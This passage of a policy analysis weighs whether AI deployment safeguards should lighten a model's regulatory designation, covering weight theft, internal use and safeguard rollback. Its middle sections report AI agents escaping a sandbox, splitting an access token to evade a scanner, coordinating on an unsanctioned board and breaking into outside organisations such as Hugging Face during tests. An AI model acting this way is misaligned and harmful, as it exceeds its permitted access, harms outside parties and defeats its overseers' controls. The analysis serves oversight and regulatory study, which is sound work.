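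Raising the designation for open weights avoids that problem. Toh and Jain propose that frontier-class models should not be freely downloadable, and that a system with removable safeguards should move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Since further training can remove most refusal training, their second rule would move up many open models near a tier boundary, including some that worst-case tests might show to be fairly harmless. Lehane's warning applies most clearly to a rule like this. If the tests show that a retrained model is very dangerous, its capabilities already justify the higher tier.

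Ignoring release mode is simple and gives developers no distinction to exploit. However, identical duties would suit neither API-only nor open-weight release. A duty to close abusive accounts would have no effect on the use of downloaded weights, and a duty to be able to withdraw any model would in effect ban publishing weights.

The best-supported option is to give a model one designation, based on what it can do, and vary the duties according to how it is released. European practice is already close to this. Mondaq describes Glasswing as the kind of staged, vetted access that EU guidance recommends for reducing systemic risk, so restricted release helps a provider meet its duties without changing the model's designation. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights could similarly trigger a new report.

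| Release mode | What the developer can do afterwards | Main weaknesses | Duties that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product that returns only results | Monitor, repair and withdraw | Customers scan code they do not own | Checks on ownership and on what the product returns |
| Public API | Monitor, block, ban, repair and withdraw | Jailbreaks, distillation, fake accounts | Repeated attack tests, monitoring, deadlines for repairs |
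| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus inspect training data | Customers train refusals away | Tests of altered models before customers use them |
| Tiered access | The same, with identified users | Shared logins, stolen accounts, careless suppliers | Identity checks, access audits, reassessment as the group grows |
| Open weights | Issue a new version, but not recall the old one | Retraining removes safeguards | Worst-case tests and notice to the regulator before publication |

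Under this arrangement, the developer of a hosted model could not avoid designation by restricting access, and the developer of an open-weight model would not have to promise controls it cannot enforce. The open-weight developer would have to do more before release, because any danger it missed would remain in the copies people had already downloaded.

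## Risks that deployment safeguards do not reduce

Hosting a model keeps its weights away from the public, but a thief can still copy them, and the developer's own staff and automated agents can still use the model to cause harm. In the earlier example of a model with 100 units of inherent risk, 40 of those units came from theft, internal use and training, and the classifier on the public service removed none of the 40. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their own tests had led to break-ins at outside organisations, with no customer involved.

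### Weight theft

Stolen weights are as hard to control as published ones, because the classifiers stay on the developer's servers and the thief can cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can only make theft harder by storing fewer copies of the weights, encrypting them, restricting which people and programs can read them, and limiting how much data leaves its network.

Limits on outgoing data help protect against the theft of model weights because the weights are large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes. Copying it through a connection capped at 10 megabytes a second would take about 22 hours, which gives the developer some time to notice. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, it would take more than two years. If a thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take a quarter of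 the time.

RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts;
3. criminal groups and malicious insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies;
5. those agencies' top-priority operations.

On RAND's scale, Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" comes close to the third level, while Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it unilaterally. OpenAI describes its security for GPT-6 Astra as its strictest, which compares it only with OpenAI's other measures. Each company sets its own standards and judges whether it meets them. There seems to be no public independent audit that places any of them at a particular RAND level.

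OpenAI's defences faced an unplanned test in July. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, agents under evaluation took administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and obtained access tokens for the cloud services that store its secrets and manage permissions. OpenAI mentions no loss of weights, but it later moved the saved copies of the main model involved and related models from their original locations into restricted storage and began changing the keys. This suggests that the copies had been easier to reach than OpenAI now thinks safe. Because the agents started inside the company's systems, the episode is better evidence about defences against insiders than about defences against an outside thief.

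### Internal use

A developer's staff and automated agents may use a model weeks before customers do, and with fewer restrictions. A classifier on the public service does not screen this internal use. Running the same classifier internally would catch an employee who asked for malware, but much of the risk comes from agents carrying out harmless requests in ways nobody approved.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work unattended for very long periods and had been opened to limited, monitored internal use. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its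 sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the method.

In the other example, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole token was never exposed to the scanner. Nobody had asked for anything harmful in either case, and a filter that checked one step at a time might have flagged little.

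OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier sessions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. That rating seems to depend partly on luck, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

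OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its staff found evidence linking its tests to the breach of Hugging Face. According to Lehane, OpenAI has since required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider internal use.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Harm can also begin while a developer is still training a model or testing it with its safeguards off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models in its July tests as "operating under reduced safeguards".

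The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally, and they used it to get out.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training runs, left each other notes in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | One internal team noticed some of this activity |
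| 26 June – 4 July | In an ExploitGym test, gained administrator control of Artifactory, which later failed under the load | Traced an alert on 27 June, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | – | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
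| 23–25 July | – | Locked down the weights of the main model involved and stopped all work with it |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in partly by using users' credentials already exposed on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

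In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the July attack. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI tools they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the May training runs, and they did not check OpenAI's report. Their review therefore gives some outside support for the scale of the July attack, but the account of what happened in training comes only from OpenAI.

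### Three more organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations.

Each test asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, the connection was open. Three things went wrong:

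- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. During roughly an hour online, the package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
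- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These models had their usual safety training but no classifiers or monitoring. The training did not prevent the attacks, because the models had instructions to attack something and mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

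### Would public safeguards have worked?

Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have caught this behaviour. OpenAI reran the hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the rate at which the models attacked systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. A reviewing model that OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

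The companies reported these results themselves, after the fact, but the results are plausible, and they narrow the argument against crediting deployment safeguards. The safeguards failed to reduce this risk because nobody had switched them on for internal use. A developer that runs them on the everyday work of its own staff and agents therefore has a fair claim to some credit for internal use.

Deployment classifiers don't reduce the risks of testing a model's raw capability, because those tests have to run with the classifiers off. The test environment has to provide the protection instead, with separate networks, no indirect route to the internet and monitoring that can stop a run. Staff must also be ready to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but its staff had already received an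 alert on 27 June and the test continued.

### Timing and frequency

The 2026 incidents show that a model can harm outsiders without any decision to release it. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had a commercial version with full safeguards, but those safeguards did not help contain the copies under test. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

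The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often such harm occurs. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the chance that a typical test will hurt someone, because all six depended on the same open connection and four hit the same company. With the connection closed, the number would probably have been zero. The attack in OpenAI's case can be counted as one event or as about 700 agents out of tens of thousands.

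There may also be undiscovered incidents. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, but it discovered them only in late July, when it looked for such incidents. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and until they do, the number of known incidents will partly depend on which developers have looked. All of these cases also arose in or around hacking tests and agent training, so they cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur in model development in general.

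For a model's designation, it matters more when tests go wrong than how often. A duty that begins at release will miss tests that go wrong before then, however often that happens.

### When a designation has to begin

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run. Throughout the lifecycle, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk, with more thorough checks before key decisions, and must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure where appropriate. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends, when the model's classifiers may only be planned.

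If strong deployment safeguards could keep a model out of the class, the regulator would have two poor options. It could wait until the safeguards were ready to test, which would leave the training period uncovered. Or it could accept the developer's promise to build them, which would do nothing about an agent that escapes during training.

A more careful version of the proposal would designate the model at the start of training and move it to a lighter class after release, once testers had confirmed that its safeguards worked. This would cover the first training run, but the other risks continue after release. The weights remain worth stealing as long as the model is useful, and the developer's staff keep using the model, testing it and training new versions of it. When OpenAI's breach occurred, customers were using a well-guarded version of the model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol.

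The Commission's broad reading of "model" may also bring some research versions within the Act. One of the internal models that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure in July was a research model from the same family as Astra, but with different later training. If the two came from the same main training run, they would count as one model, and the provider's lifecycle duties should cover both. Putting Astra in a lighter class because of the classifiers on its public service would then have relaxed the rules for the research model too, though it never had those classifiers. If they came from different runs, the research model might fall outside the Act, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

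### Limiting credit to misuse duties

Supporters of a safeguard credit can accept that safeguards do not reduce these risks and still argue for a narrower credit. The model would stay in its class, and its developer would keep every duty on security, internal use and incidents. If the developer had good classifiers, only its duties aimed at misuse by the public would become lighter, because that is the risk the classifiers reduce.

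The difficulty is that some duties address several risks at once.

| Duty | Risks it addresses | Should good public safeguards lighten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports on public misuse | Public misuse | Yes |
| Review of misuse risk before each new public version | Public misuse | Yes, with a faster or narrower review |
| Attack tests on the public service | Public misuse | No, because the credit depends on their results |
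| Tests of the model with safeguards off | All of them | No |
| Weight security | Theft | No |
| Limits on and monitoring of internal agents | Internal use, training and testing | Only where the same safeguards also run internally |
| Incident reporting | All of them | No |

Tests with the safeguards off show how much damage a thief could do with the weights and how strong a sandbox the next test will need. The duty to run them is the easiest to cut by mistake, because they often measure whether a model could write an exploit or help with a weapon and so can look like misuse tests. A developer might argue that the results no longer matter once a classifier blocks such requests.

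Distillation is also hard to classify as a deployment risk or a security risk, because it happens through the public service but produces a copy outside the developer's control. A regulator should treat measures against it as part of security, so that a developer with a good record of blocking harmful requests still has to watch for anyone sending large numbers of harmless ones to copy the model.

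Safeguards should not reduce a developer's duty to report incidents, because outsiders may have no other way of learning what happened. Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the hijacking of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents, but would not say when it received the report. If credit for safeguards had removed the model from the systemic-risk class, those deadlines would no longer have applied to it. Lehane wants developers to be required to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach during development or evaluation. Such an organisation may need to change its passwords even if the model's public release has a strong classifier.

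The narrower credit is therefore defensible, although the earlier incentive example suggested that it may be too small to change what developers build. A legislature could enlarge it by also relaxing weight security requirements, but that would make models easier to steal in exchange for better protection against misuse.

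## What happens when safeguards are weakened after a lighter designation

Even a credit limited to misuse duties depends on the safeguards staying as strong as they were when the developer earned it. Rollback is the weakening or loss of a safeguard after that point. It takes four forms:

- removal, in which the developer switches the safeguard off;
- loosening, in which the developer lets more requests through, usually to stop blocking harmless ones;
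- decay, in which the safeguard stays the same but attackers get better at beating it;
- a change of release mode, such as offering fine-tuning or publishing the weights.

Safeguards can decay without any decision by the developer, so a rule that only forbids developers from weakening them would not cover this. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as robust over time, but it does not guarantee that they will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

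### Why a developer might weaken a safeguard

Safeguards cost money to run. Monitoring like OpenAI's adds about 20% to the computing bill for the uses it covers, so a developer that dropped it would cut that bill by about a sixth. Safeguards also annoy customers, and a biologist whose questions one company keeps blocking can take them to a competitor.

Some loosening is an improvement, such as when a new classifier blocks fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones. A regulator therefore has to measure which requests are still blocked, because refusals could fall with either a better classifier or a laxer one.

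A developer can reverse most of these changes. It can switch a classifier back on within hours or stop offering fine-tuning, although it cannot take back the answers users obtained in the meantime. But nobody can recall copies of published weights, even if the regulator returns the model to the heavier class the same day, so any check has to happen before publication. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly calls for a new review if releasing the weights or enabling fine-tuning makes the existing assessment out of date.

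### How developers' commitments have changed

The largest recent change to a developer's commitments came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

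Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In April, Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

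Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later models. According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition". The argument is coherent, but Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

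Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the company's narrower promise to maintain the classifiers and other ASL-3 protections, after four revisions in under five months. A regulator might therefore do better to give credit for a specific safeguard already in operation than for a general promise to keep risk acceptable, though one company's policy is weak evidence for this.

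In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it was guarding against involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, the other threat the standard covers, it expected the danger to come from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company. The first reason is incomplete because a single insider who stole and published the weights could also give everyone the unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that this was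 unlikely, but it did not address the possibility in its explanation.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for a similar change in future. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
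2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
3. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a competitor's unguarded model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. OpenAI does not seem to have announced using it.

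The third condition is weak on its own because it depends on how careful the competitor is. Suppose OpenAI's classifier removes 95% of public misuse and the competitor's removes 60%. OpenAI could weaken its own to just above 60%, which in the earlier example would raise a model's remaining risk from 43 units to nearly 64. The first condition should prevent this unless misusers could do as much harm with the competitor's model anyway. A legal credit would need a minimum that did not fall whenever another company lowered its standards.

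None of these changes followed a legal credit for safeguards, so they show that developers revise their commitments but are not evidence that credit causes rollback. Credit could instead discourage rollback, because a developer that would lose its lighter designation might keep a safeguard it would otherwise drop.

Commitments also become stricter. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has begun monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic's April 2026 revision let its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. A regulator cannot predict from this record whether a given safeguard will be stronger or weaker in a year, so it would have to keep checking.

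### Paragraph 42 and the speed of reversal

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines provide a way to undo a lighter designation. Under paragraph 42, a provider that has persuaded the Commission to take its model out of the systemic-risk class must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision changes substantially, if it knows such a change is coming, or if the decision is found to have relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, which puts the model back in the class. It can also designate the model separately, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

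The procedure in paragraph 42 suits the evidence of capability that the Commission accepts, because a model's architecture does not change suddenly and a provider knows in advance if it plans to train the model further. The Commission does not accept classifiers as grounds for leaving the class. If a legislature allowed the Commission to accept them, the procedure would be too slow.

Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak for an exempt model on 1 March. The provider takes two weeks to confirm that it works and notify the Commission. The Commission would presumably have to send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply, as it must before rejecting a provider's initial arguments. That might take another month, so the model would return to the class in mid-April. For about six weeks, the classifier would have been unreliable and the provider would have had no duty under Article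 55 to do anything about it.

Paragraph 42 also doesn't define a "substantial" change or set a deadline for notifying the Commission again, although the decision that grants the exemption could set one. Without a definition, a provider that loosens a classifier slightly every week for a year may never make a change that looks substantial by itself.

Article 93 of the AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, offers a better way to keep safeguards in place. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to mitigate the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to add mitigations, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

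Under Article 93, the provider benefits from its safeguards because the Commission stops pursuing the matter, but it is also legally required to keep them. This avoids the circularity described earlier. The model stays in the systemic-risk class throughout. A legislature could use the same kind of binding commitment to support a credit for safeguards.

### The terms of a conditional credit

A conditional credit lapses if the safeguard gets weaker or the developer can no longer show that it works. The table gives six terms for such a credit, with illustrative figures for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons.

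| Term | What it might require | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Named safeguard | The classifier runs on all public access to the model and covers a stated list of topics | The developer substituting a weaker control |
| Measured floor | Testers with a biology degree, 40 hours and publicly known techniques find no universal jailbreak | Loosening and decay |
| Notice before change | Two weeks before loosening the classifier, three months before publishing the weights | Removal, loosening and changes of release mode |
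| Monitoring | Daily test requests from ordinary accounts, and a log of every version of the classifier | Removal or loosening without notice |
| Expiry | The credit ends three months after the last independent test | Decay |
| Automatic return | If the classifier falls below the floor and the developer does not repair it within a week, the heavier class applies again | Delay by the regulator |

The minimum standard for safeguards matters most because it defines what counts as weakening. A regulator could adapt metrics from OpenAI's framework, such as how often red teamers succeed with given resources, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI offers these only as illustrations and does not commit to any particular score.

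The law would have to specify a notice period, because companies do not always give advance notice. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It generally reports changes to its safeguards in its next Risk Report, which may come months later.

Automatic return removes the delay described in paragraph 42, since the regulator does not have to reach a new decision. The developer could still appeal, but the heavier duties would apply in the meantime. Automatic return works only for duties that the developer can resume quickly. A developer can start sending misuse reports again within days, but rebuilding lapsed protection against theft may take months, and a thief may already have copied the weights. A conditional credit is therefore a poor reason to suspend security duties, however strict its terms.

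### How long a removal goes unnoticed

Suppose a developer removes a safeguard without telling anyone and the regulator finds out at its next check. If removal is equally likely at any time between checks, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, which is six months with annual checks and about six weeks with quarterly checks.

Checks can also miss a removal. If checks are T apart and each one detects the removal with probability q, then

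average delay = T × (1/q − 1/2).

The last column of the table is for the earlier model with 100 units of inherent risk, assuming that the units measure expected harm per year and that removing the classifier raises the risk from 43 to 100.

| Time between checks | Average delay if every check works | Average delay if each check has an 80% chance of detection | Extra harm during the delay, if every check works |
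|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 9 months | 28.5 units |
| Three months | About 6 weeks | About 10 weeks | 7.1 units |
| One month | About 2 weeks | About 3 weeks | 2.4 units |
| One day | 12 hours | 18 hours | 0.1 units |

A developer that knows the date of each check could remove the classifier the day after one check and restore it the day before the next, and the regulator would never find out. Choosing a random date within each quarter would prevent this. It would raise the average delay in detecting a removal from a little over six weeks to about seven and a half, because some checks would fall almost six months apart, but the longer delay seems worth accepting.

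A regulator can also detect loosening with automated requests. Suppose it sends 100 varied harmful requests a day to a classifier that should block 99% of them, and investigates whenever five or more get through in a day. If the results are independent, it would investigate a classifier that still blocks 99% about once a year by chance. If the developer loosened the classifier so that it blocked only 95%, the regulator would investigate within two days on average.

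These requests would not detect decay because they use attacks the regulator already knows, so the regulator would also need skilled testers.

### What the conditions would cost

Strict conditions could discourage developers from improving their safeguards. Anthropic planned from the start to keep updating its classifiers with what it learned from monitoring, bounties and reported jailbreaks. If every update needed two weeks' notice, a known jailbreak would stay usable for two weeks after the developer had a fix ready. The developer might also keep a classifier that wrongly blocks students and doctors, to avoid reopening its case with the regulator.

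The notice rule should therefore apply only to changes that loosen the safeguard. A developer could install a repair immediately and report it the same day. Some updates both repair and loosen the safeguard, for instance by stopping a new jailbreak while letting through more borderline chemistry questions. The developer could run a standard test on such an update and install it without waiting if the result stayed above the floor.

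Under the terms above, the developer loses the credit if it fails to repair a weakness in time, so it benefits from finding weaknesses early. If the credit instead lapsed whenever somebody found a jailbreak, the developer would have a reason not to look for one, and might cancel its bounty programme or take longer to confirm reports. The penalty for hiding a weakness should be larger than the value of the credit.

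Frequent expert testing can also lower the quality of the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic moved its comprehensive capability assessments from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over better methods. Frequent safeguard tests would probably put similar pressure on the few people who can do them well. This is a reason to automate the daily checks and reserve the experts for inventing new attacks.

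Finally, conditions make the credit worth less to the developer. In the earlier incentive example, building a safeguard was worthwhile only if the credit was worth at least 3 units, or 4 if the developer also had to pay for the checks. If a credit worth 4 units a year lapses for three months, it is worth only 3 that year, and a developer that pays for its own checks would not build the safeguard. The legislature would have to fund the checks or offer a larger credit, and a larger credit would suspend more of the duties that protect the public when the safeguard fails.
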